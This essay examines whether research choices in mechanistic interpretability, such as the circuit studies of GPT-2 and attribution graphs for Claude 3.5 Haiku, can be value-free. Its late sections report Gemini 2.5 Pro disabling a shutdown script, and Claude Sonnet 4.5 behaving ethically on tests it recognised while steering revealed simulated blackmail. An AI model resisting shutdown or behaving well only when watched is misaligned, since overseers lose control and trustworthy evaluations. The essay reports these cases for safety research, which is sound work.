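# Choosing what to explain in a neural network, and whether the choice can be value-free

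## What researchers choose when they explain a network, and what "value-free" means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network and try to describe the steps that lead from an input to an output. Even a small network contains far more structure than a person can take in, so they describe only part of it. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether scientists can reason about evidence without drawing on their moral, social and practical aims, and whether they should try. The "value-free ideal" is the view that they should try. Whether it can hold for interpretability depends on what researchers choose and at which point.

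### A sentence about Mary and John

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. Its intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

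GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it tends to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and set out to explain how the model does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, a difference at which the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

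The right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also gave probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the cases GPT-2 small gets wrong, reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is 79.7%. The model's measured success at this task therefore depends on the prompts and on what counts as success.

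### Why a complete description explains nothing

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers know every weight, can compute every activation exactly and can intervene anywhere in the network. They still do not understand the network. The paper describes a limiting case, the "straightforward explanation", which is a full trace of the calculation on one input. The trace is a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input.

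For the sentence about Mary and John, the trace would cover the arithmetic of more than a hundred million weights and end with a larger number for "Mary" than for "John". Although the trace would be complete and correct, a reader would not learn from it why the model prefers "Mary", or what the model would do with a slightly different sentence.

The trace lacks compression, and faster computers don't help because they only produce traces more quickly. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that is shorter than the observations and lets them reproduce those observations or predict new ones. Shortness is necessary but not sufficient (a zip file is short), and a short account leaves things out. Someone has to decide what to drop, either directly or by adopting a procedure for it.

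### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers can shorten an explanation by naming only the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. If the network is drawn as a diagram of components, with arrows for the information that flows between them, a circuit is a subset of those components and arrows that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

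Wang and colleagues traced IOI to 26 of these 144 heads. On their account, these heads together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) then turn attention away from "John", and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

To test such a claim, researchers use ablation: they overwrite a component's activity and see what changes. The result depends on the replacement, which can be zero, an average, or the component's activity on another input. Wang and colleagues found zero a poor choice because it is arbitrary, later components may rely on the usual output of earlier ones, and the results were noisy. They used averages instead. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information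 that a name is repeated, and the heads that detect repeats would appear to do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

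A good faithfulness score is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, which had a gap of only 0.1 and so scored better on faithfulness than the larger one. They preferred the larger circuit because it includes "backup" heads. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, these backups unexpectedly took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They therefore added another criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. The larger circuit passed when they removed parts at random or by type, while the smaller one failed. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 even for the larger circuit.

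Both criteria compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the steps inside the model. Two calculations can produce the same output for every input through different steps.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and neurons, the individual units in a layer, are parts that the network's designers put there. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to explain one by one, so researchers look for patterns spread over many neurons, called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a component's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. In the IOI case, a researcher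 might look for a direction in that space along which activity rises whenever a name has already appeared.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the internal pattern and sometimes for what the pattern stands for, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a text. They call these the "vehicle" and the "content", terms borrowed from philosophy. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concede that "feature" still lacks a satisfying formal definition, though they think even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Finding a feature for a concept also doesn't show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers found a single direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing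 requests, but the model may represent refusal in other, undiscovered ways.

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of entries from a large dictionary, and its training rewards both accuracy and using few entries. Researchers treat each entry as a candidate feature and usually name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

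### The chain of choices

Sharkey and colleagues break circuit research into steps: define a task, divide the network into parts, find the parts that matter for the task, describe and test them, and validate the result. There are seven steps if we add the aim at the start and count scoring, reporting and naming separately.

| Choice | Question | Answer in the IOI work |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What is the explanation for? | To show that a detailed account of a natural language behaviour is feasible |
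| Behaviour | Which pattern of inputs and outputs? | Completing IOI sentences from 15 templates |
| Units | What counts as a part? | Attention heads, each at a given position in the text |
| Importance score | Which number ranks the parts? | The change in logit difference when activity from a three-name sentence replaces a head's own |
| Cut-off | How high must a part score? | Heads with a large effect, plus the eight strongest backup heads |
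| Report | What goes into the published account? | The 26 heads, the tests they passed and the worst cases |
| Label | What name does each part get? | "Name mover", "S-inhibition", "backup" and others |

Each answer limits what researchers can find in later steps. A head that contributes a lot to grammar but nothing to the gap between the two names scores near zero, so researchers leave it out of the explanation.

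The choice of units also had a large effect. Besides attention heads, GPT-2 small contains blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Wang and colleagues left these out of their explanation. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on the MLPs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the MLPs to later work.

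The table is ordered by what depends on what, but actual research is less orderly. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers go back and forth between guesses and custom experiments until they are satisfied, and their papers usually present only the final description.

It is also debatable how many of the seven are really choices. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", as if it had natural divisions. Williams and colleagues doubt that it does, and think researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it serves causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists, for example, study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the true one. If networks do have natural divisions, the choice of units has a right answer, and a researcher's aims decide only which part to study first. Otherwise, those aims affect many more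 of the later choices.

### Epistemic and contextual values

Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger describe the usual distinction between epistemic and contextual values in *Scientific Objectivity*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Epistemic (or cognitive) values are qualities that philosophers take as signs that a theory is true, such as predictive accuracy, scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with other accepted theories. Contextual values are moral, personal, social, political and cultural values, such as justice or the conservation of nature. The wish to make AI systems safer and the wish for a result that a company can use are both contextual.

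"Value-free" research has always allowed for judgement about epistemic values, such as simplicity and fit with the data. These values can conflict, as when a complicated curve fits the data better than a simple one, and no formula determines how much simplicity is worth. Choosing between the two IOI circuits required this kind of judgement. The smaller circuit is simpler, the larger accounts for more of what the model does when damaged, and a researcher can weigh these advantages without considering social values. Defenders of value-freedom accept such judgements, but some critics object. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that a preference for simplicity can itself carry political assumptions, which would make the distinction between epistemic and social values less clear than it looks.

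### A norm and a claim about what is possible

Reiss and Sprenger, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define the value-free ideal as the view that "Scientists should strive to minimize the influence of contextual values on scientific reasoning", for example when gathering evidence and accepting theories. The value-neutrality thesis is that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and assess or accept theories "without making contextual value judgments".

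The ideal is about what science should be, while the thesis is about what it can be. As Elliott stresses in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, the ideal is compatible with values playing a role in science. Its requirement is that they should not play a role in judging whether a hypothesis is justified. A survey that found political motives in every laboratory would therefore not refute it.

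Scholars disagree about how far the desirability of value-free science depends on whether it is attainable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason from "ought implies can", the principle that an ideal is reasonable only if people can attain it at least to some degree. Because neutrality is hard to sustain in interpretability, they conclude that the ideal seems unattainable and probably undesirable. Brown also rejects the ideal in *For Values in Science*, but thinks this is a bad argument against it because an unreachable goal can still be worth pursuing. Menon and Stegenga use that point to defend the ideal in *Sisyphean Science* (2023), arguing that scientists should act as if science should be value-free, even if a purely value-free science is unattainable and would be undesirable.

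Brown has the stronger argument here, because the ideal asks scientists to minimize the influence of contextual values, which they can do even if they cannot eliminate it. To defeat the ideal, a critic has to show that scientists sometimes *ought* to let these values influence their work. Most philosophers who specialize in the subject think such arguments succeed. Elliott describes a majority and Brown a near consensus, and both include themselves in it.

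If one interpretability team ablates with zeros and another with averages, and they find different circuits, their results depend on that choice. This alone doesn't show that a contextual value influenced the choice, which could have been arbitrary or purely epistemic. It gives even less reason to think that such an influence would have been welcome.

### Topic, evidence and content

People who say that interpretability is or isn't value-free may have any of three questions in mind.

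The first question is whether values influence the choice of topic. Researchers chose to study names in sentences about shops when they could have studied flattery or racial stereotypes. Reiss and Sprenger report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that philosophers almost universally accept the influence of values on the choice of research problem, and the value-free ideal permits it.

The main dispute is over whether values set the standard of evidence. A researcher who only wants to understand GPT-2 might accept 87% of the logit difference as enough to say that a circuit explains IOI. One who wants to certify a medical system might not, because a mistake there could hurt someone. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

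Values may also enter an explanation through its wording. The label "name mover" seems harmless, but labeling a feature "deception" is both a description and a condemnation. Elliott discusses a similar case from social science. Researchers can't test whether friendship improves well-being without first deciding what well-being is, and that decision is partly moral.

The philosopher Hugh Lacey uses a separate term for each of these senses of value-freedom: autonomy for the research agenda, impartiality for the acceptance of theories, and neutrality for what the theories state. A field can have one without the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conflate two of them when they conclude that both the choice of study and the standard for a convincing result are highly value-laden. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept the first claim without giving up the ideal, so the second claim needs its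 own argument.

The middle steps in the chain are the hardest to classify. Brown lists decisions about acceptable methods among the external parts of science, where the usual version of the value-free ideal allows values. Reiss and Sprenger's version excludes values from gathering evidence. Choosing attention heads as units, or averages over three-name sentences as the replacement in an ablation, is both a decision about method and part of gathering the evidence.

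## Which behaviours get studied, and which cases get shown

The value-free ideal lets moral and practical aims guide the choice of topic, so researchers can pick a behaviour for any reason without violating it. Problems arise when readers treat results on the chosen behaviours as evidence about neural networks in general. Whether that inference is justified depends on how researchers picked the behaviours and how many failed attempts they left out.

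### What makes a behaviour convenient

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". A person can write down the rule for finding the right name before looking inside the model. They also used only names that are a single token in GPT-2 small, so the model gives the whole answer in one prediction.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) made similar choices for arithmetic. Because small models are poor at mathematics, the researchers designed a simple task to draw out a mathematical behaviour, and checked that GPT-2 small showed it before they looked for a circuit. In one prompt, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with the last two digits. They scored it by subtracting the total probability of the other years from the total probability of the years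 after the start year. The score can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

The details of the task also depended on what was convenient. GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but encodes common ones such as 1700 as a single token. Hanna and colleagues excluded the single-token years, because the model would never receive "17" and "00" as separate tokens in ordinary text.

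They also needed a counterfactual prompt, a near copy of the original that changes only the information of interest, so they replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the model makes more mistakes if researchers put that component's new activity into the original run. When everything outside their circuit ran on the 01 sentences, the model still scored 72.7%.

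| Requirement | What it makes possible | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | A single number to measure | Essays, long arguments, plans |
| Clean counterfactual prompt | Changing one piece of information at a time | Behaviours that depend on a whole text, such as tone |
| Reliable performance | Confidence that there is a mechanism to find | Errors and rare behaviours |
| A rule that people can state | A hypothesis to test | Memorized facts |

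Researchers also choose how to describe a behaviour. GPT-2 small gives high probability to years shortly after the start year, but the probability drops for years more than 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned roughly how long wars and dynasties last. Their main measure does not capture the drop, because it scores every later year as equally correct. A researcher interested in historical knowledge could have described the same outputs as "estimating durations", scored them differently and perhaps found other components.

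*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the general reason for preferring clearly defined behaviours: their circuits are easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague behaviour. Researchers had already explained how a few small models handle all the inputs they were trained for. Doing the same for language models was then intractable, so researchers studied them one task at a time.

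### What researchers study now

Researchers are still using IOI in 2026. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which is about evaluating interpretability research, includes it among its replication tasks, along with greater-than, completing acronyms, predicting argument names in Python documentation, and checking whether brackets balance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses IOI alongside addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

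Some newer tasks cover harder subjects. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the model is given a goal and some hypotheses in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and has to predict the next command. The task keeps the familiar format of a short prompt and one correct label. Multiple-choice science questions similarly reduce an answer to a choice among a few options.

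People still choose which task to study when the analysis is automated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes hypotheses about the parts of a circuit and designs experiments to test them. A researcher specifies the task and the circuit before the agent starts.

A more basic problem is that a model may use several mechanisms for what people define as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on datasets mixing two tasks that the model handles differently, existing methods returned a single circuit combining both mechanisms. This circuit was about as faithful as the circuits found for each task separately. Even variants of the same task sometimes produced circuits that shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's examples.

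The proposed remedy is to group the examples by mechanism, without using the task labels, before searching for circuits. This makes the result depend less on how people divide up tasks, though someone still has to choose the examples. The groups are also only hypotheses, which researchers test by comparing the circuits.

Sharkey and colleagues describe a related problem, drawing on work by Joseph Miller and colleagues. A circuit can match the model well on average across a dataset but poorly on individual examples. They suggest that choosing a task first may be the wrong way to reverse-engineer a network, and that learning the division into tasks from the network itself might be better.

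### Streetlight interpretability

Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find circuits for an arbitrary task. They report that attempts on arbitrary circuits have been less successful. They call this practice "streetlight interpretability", after the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

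Their example is a 2023 investigation by Google DeepMind into how language models recall facts. Even this team began by finding a narrow task, naming the sport an athlete plays. The researchers could read the sport from the model's activations after its early layers, but they couldn't explain how those layers produced it. They concluded that they fell short of their main goal. Their best guess was that the early layers act as a lookup table, with few or no meaningful intermediate steps.

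This is only one investigation, and its task was also chosen for a reason. The team wanted to study a computation spread over many neurons, and expected factual recall to be one. The result is still informative, because the task has a short answer and the model performs it well, but the task doesn't follow a rule. No one can work out from the name "Michael Jordan" that he played basketball. So of the requirements in the table, the last may do the most to make interpretability look easy.

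However, choosing a task with a simple rule doesn't guarantee a simple result. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might do this by ordinary addition with carrying. The network instead learned an unexpected method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood it only afterwards.

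The streetlight problem arises when researchers study only easy tasks, which makes it hard to know how widely their findings apply. They make this choice before seeing results, and readers can see it because the paper names the task. Cherry-picking happens after the results are in. If a researcher tries twenty prompts and publishes only the three clearest, readers may never learn about the other seventeen, and without them can't tell how often the method works. A paper that reports every result on an easy task avoids cherry-picking but still has the streetlight problem.

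### The one-quarter figure

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of behaviours than the early circuit papers. The researchers worked at Anthropic and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Their case studies include arithmetic, poetry, refusals, invented answers and a version of the model trained to have a hidden goal.

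A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method. The researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how they affected one another and the output. They pruned the graph, grouped related features by hand, and then tested the resulting account by changing activity in the original model.

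For one prompt, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer to this prompt.

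Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify precisely. The examples they published are successes, which they call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They add that even these examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The model may handle the other three quarters in a way that people could understand. The tool could have missed such a mechanism, because the replacement only approximates the original and doesn't explain how the attention patterns arise. Those prompts may also work differently from the published ones. If every prompt the researchers could explain had a certain kind of mechanism, anywhere from 25% to 100% of all the prompts they tried could have it.

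Their results on poetry show the same uncertainty. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line of a couplet began, and that changing these features changed how the line ended. They had expected the model to improvise its rhymes at the end of a line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and say that in the rest, their replacement model may lack the relevant features or the model may not have planned. If the features they found do reflect planning, the model planned in at least about half of the poems and possibly in all of them.

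The researchers chose which prompts to try, so the quarter isn't a success rate for ordinary use either. A random sample of users' requests could give a higher or lower figure. The researchers also judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying", and another team might use a stricter or looser standard.

Readers can infer that failures were common, and therefore that finding nothing is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 16%. These numbers are made up, and the detection rate for dangerous mechanisms could be quite different. But Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that if their methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

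To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers tried to choose their case studies before running the validation experiments, and they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. So although they selected prompts with readable graphs, they tried not to select prompts based on whether they passed the tests. This makes the individual explanations more credible, but it doesn't make the examples more representative.

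Some of the researchers' conclusions are about what is typical, not just what exists. They write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" and appear in almost every prompt they investigated. This claim is well supported only if parallel paths are also visible in the graphs they couldn't otherwise make sense of.

### Random and adversarial sampling

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) had already called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works. They accept that a striking success can be a useful illustration, but they object to judging a method by its best results, because people will then overestimate it.

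They also worry about which methods the field will favour. Some features of a network are probably easier for people to understand than others. If researchers report only the easier ones, a method that works only for simple features will look as good as one that also handles complex features. For example, a method that ties each concept to a single neuron does well on concepts that sit in one neuron, even though a method that allows combinations of neurons is more general.

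Räuker and colleagues therefore want researchers to test their methods on tasks and components chosen at random or adversarially (to make the method fail), and to say so when a method succeeds only in limited cases. Random samples show how well a method usually works, which may matter most to someone who wants to understand networks in general. Someone who relies on a method to catch rare but dangerous behaviour needs adversarial samples, because they show how badly the method can go wrong.

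A network's components can be listed, so they are easy to sample at random. A researcher could draw ten of GPT-2 small's attention heads, for example. There is no such list of behaviours. A researcher could draw prompts from the training text, from users' conversations or from situations in which a mistake would hurt someone, and the success rate might differ between these sources. Random sampling stops researchers from picking the cases they like, but they still have to decide what to sample from. If they choose the dangerous situations because harm matters most, a contextual value has influenced the sample even though the cases were drawn at random.

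Researchers have taken up parts of this programme. Wang and colleagues tested completeness using random and worst-case sets of heads, although they picked the task by hand. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific but not consistent, and a circuit for one well-chosen example would not have revealed the inconsistency.

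Räuker and colleagues also propose planting a flaw in a network and seeing whether a method helps people find it. The person who plants the flaw picks the target, and everyone can check the answer. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark by Stephen Casper and colleagues that did this with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

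### Why it is hard to detect cherry-picking afterwards

Perhaps readers could let researchers choose freely and check later for signs of selection. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this for a simpler kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". A single decision usually has many possible counterfactual explanations.

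Their definition starts with all the explanations that the permitted models and methods can produce for a case. A stated criterion, such as changing as few facts as possible, ranks them, with a fixed rule for ties. A provider cherry-picks if it reports an explanation that isn't ranked first. For example, a bank cherry-picks if it claims to prefer the fewest changes but hides the explanation "you would have got the loan if you were a man" and reports one that changes more facts.

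The bank can hide this by changing the criterion afterwards, which Hinns and colleagues call "omittance". In one of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes alters a woman's income and gender. If the bank instead measures the overall distance between the original and the altered case, the top-ranked explanation alters her income, contract and age. Both criteria are standard, and an auditor who sees only the second explanation will find nothing wrong.

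For their main experiment, they trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on a widely used dataset about adults' incomes. They generated explanations with a program that changes randomly chosen facts about a person and stops at the first combination that alters the decision. In half of the runs, the program could change any fact. In the other half, which imitated a cherry-picking provider, it couldn't change sensitive facts such as sex or marital status. They varied the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) for both the models and the explanations. This gave 200 runs, each averaged over the same 500 people.

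They then compared the runs in 100 pairs with matching seeds. In 25 of them, the restricted run changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted one, so the cherry-picked explanations were better by this measure. The restriction made a difference overall, since otherwise one would expect a more even split. But an auditor normally sees only one run, and the variation between seeds was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking.

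More access makes detection easier, up to a point. In another example, an auditor who had the full code and the stated criterion found no discrepancies in the first ten cases, but there were eight in the first 100. If 8% of cases reveal the problem, a random check of ten will miss it about 43% of the time, and a check of fifty less than 2%. Even a perfect check can confirm only that the published explanations follow from the stated procedure, and the provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them. With only the explanations and no information about how the provider made them, detection is infeasible under almost all realistic conditions.

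Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules fixed beforehand are a better safeguard. They recommend declaring random seeds in advance or averaging over many, publishing all settings, and agreeing on common standards within a field such as banking.

Their experiments involve tables of personal data and a provider who wants to deceive, so they don't measure how common cherry-picking is in circuit research. But circuit researchers also choose among many prompts, seeds and scores, and readers can't infer the failures from the published successes. Readers know the one-quarter figure only because Lindsey and colleagues disclosed it.

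A comparable rule for circuit research would require researchers to choose their prompts and define success in advance, then report a result for every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say they didn't formally register their hypotheses in advance. The rule would still allow exploratory work, in which the best findings may be ones that no one predicted, such as the planned rhymes, because researchers can commit to a sample of poems without a theory of what they will find.

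Someone still has to choose the rules, even when they are fixed in advance. The definition of cherry-picking assumes that the criterion is sound, and Hinns and colleagues leave open whether it is fair. If a field agrees to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, individual providers can no longer switch criteria to suit themselves, but the field has still decided what counts as a good explanation.

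### The case for starting with easy examples

Researchers have good reasons to start with simple tasks. They have a better idea of what a correct explanation would look like, which makes it easier to notice when a method goes wrong. In the IOI work, for example, the task was so well defined that Wang and colleagues could recognize the backup heads, which complicate ablation experiments in general. If they had started with an arbitrary behaviour, they might not have been able to tell a backup mechanism from a mistake in their method.

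Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to early microscopes, which biologists valued for what they revealed long before anyone knew how typical those observations were. They argue that case studies of what a method reveals are ultimately the best way to judge it.

A single success can also settle some questions. One well-tested poem is enough to refute the claim that language models never prepare a rhyme before starting the line, however many other poems the researchers failed to explain. Selecting cases is harmless here, but it becomes a problem when the claim is about how often models plan, or when someone concludes that a model is safe because a search found nothing.

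It is less certain that success on easy cases will lead to success on hard ones. Better tools and more work should be enough if the hard cases just contain more of the same sorts of mechanisms, but the Google DeepMind investigation gives a reason to doubt that they do. If the early layers store facts as a lookup table, even a perfect tool would find no intermediate steps there to explain.

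## Choosing by usefulness or aiming at complete understanding

Even researchers who report every result need a reason to study one part of a network rather than another. In December 2025, members of two interpretability teams published opposing views on what that reason should be. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose problems by how much they matter for AI safety. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defended the goal of understanding networks completely.

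### From a valued outcome to a measurable task

The pragmatic method begins with an outcome that researchers value. The Google DeepMind team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, to "go well". The researchers pick a stepping-stone goal, which they call a North Star, that would bring this outcome closer. Because the North Star usually concerns future models that no one can study yet, they then choose a proxy task, which is something measurable that they can attempt on a current model. Two of their examples go like this:

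| Step | Testing models | Catching schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Valued outcome | People can tell how safe future models are | People catch an AI that is working against them |
| North Star | Models stop acting differently when someone tests them | Researchers can find hidden goals in powerful models |
| Proxy task | Suppress test-specific behaviour in a current model | Train a hidden goal into a model and have other researchers look for it |

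A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more elaborate only if those fail.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the network's internals. In one investigation, researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there. The explanation may not apply to other models, because Palisade, another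 research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Nanda and colleagues accept that much of this work isn't mechanistic interpretability and say they don't mind what people call it. Later research updates from Engels and others come from the "Language Model Interpretability team".

The method lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should normally move on. They should also begin in a setting that resembles future systems, which excludes GPT-2 small. A project like the IOI study would need an unusually convincing case for its usefulness.

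### Which premises are about values

Nanda and colleagues name two premises behind their approach: their main priority is that AGI goes well, and they want their work to be useful within about ten years. Both are about what the researchers want, so a person could reject them without being wrong about neural networks.

They say that either premise alone would justify some of the approach. They would work in roughly the same way if they had different long-term goals, and they would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away. Their belief that AGI could arrive in two to five years mainly adds urgency, because they think the scenarios where it arrives that soon are the most important to influence.

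They concede that North Stars matter less for someone who simply wants to understand networks. But they think such a person should still test insights on objective tasks, because researchers easily fool themselves. This is a claim about evidence, and someone with no interest in AI safety could accept it.

Much of the programme therefore fits the value-free ideal, because the team chooses its topics for moral reasons and then tests by experiment whether the method works. Moral aims are harder to separate from the assessment of results when the team decides what counts as a contribution. Nanda and colleagues require an explanation to be relevant to safety if it is to be valuable in its own right, and not just as a demonstration of a method. A correct, well-supported account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names would not meet this requirement, so a reader who took the team's output as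 a picture of what networks contain would not learn of it.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The main example in the pragmatic post is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that goes against what the developers intend, such as blackmailing someone in a simulated scenario. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one, so the tests were measuring this "evaluation awareness".

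Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in activation space along which researchers can push a model. Researchers usually make one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting the activations to get v = a(x₁) − a(x₂), where x₁ involves a concept and x₂ doesn't. Replacing an activation h with h − αv, for some positive number α, should then weaken the concept. When the team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

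The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of research on them. Nanda and colleagues conclude from this case that a very incomplete understanding can be enough to repair a broken safety test.

However, the rise from 0% to 8% has two possible explanations. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's suspicion that it was in a test and so revealed how it would otherwise behave. Or the vector may have been mixed up with concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues raise the second possibility but don't think it is what happened. Lindsey told them that several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead to blackmail. Perhaps those vectors suppressed only the remarks and left the awareness intact, or perhaps the first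 vector did something extra.

One way to check whether the vector only removes suspicion of tests would be to subtract it in situations that the model already treats as real. If it does, the model's behaviour there should hardly change. The intervention usefully exposed a flaw in the tests, but anyone who wants to treat 8% as a better estimate of misalignment needs to know what the vector represents, which is the sort of knowledge Gao wants from interpretability.

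The case is also a poor example of choosing a task first. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in ordinary use. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. In this project, he thought aiming for a higher rate of misalignment would have been actively bad, since the researchers needed the rate to be a result and not a target.

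### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping that they would make any activation readable. Researchers scored SAEs on how accurately they reproduced activations and how few features they used, the two things that SAE training rewards. The team improved these scores but couldn't say what the improvement meant, because although a perfect copy would have been valuable, no one knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose.

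Even the apparent size of the error depended on how researchers reported it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations in one layer with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually left a language model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in papers because they reported the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse, because the last improvements in loss take the most computing power.

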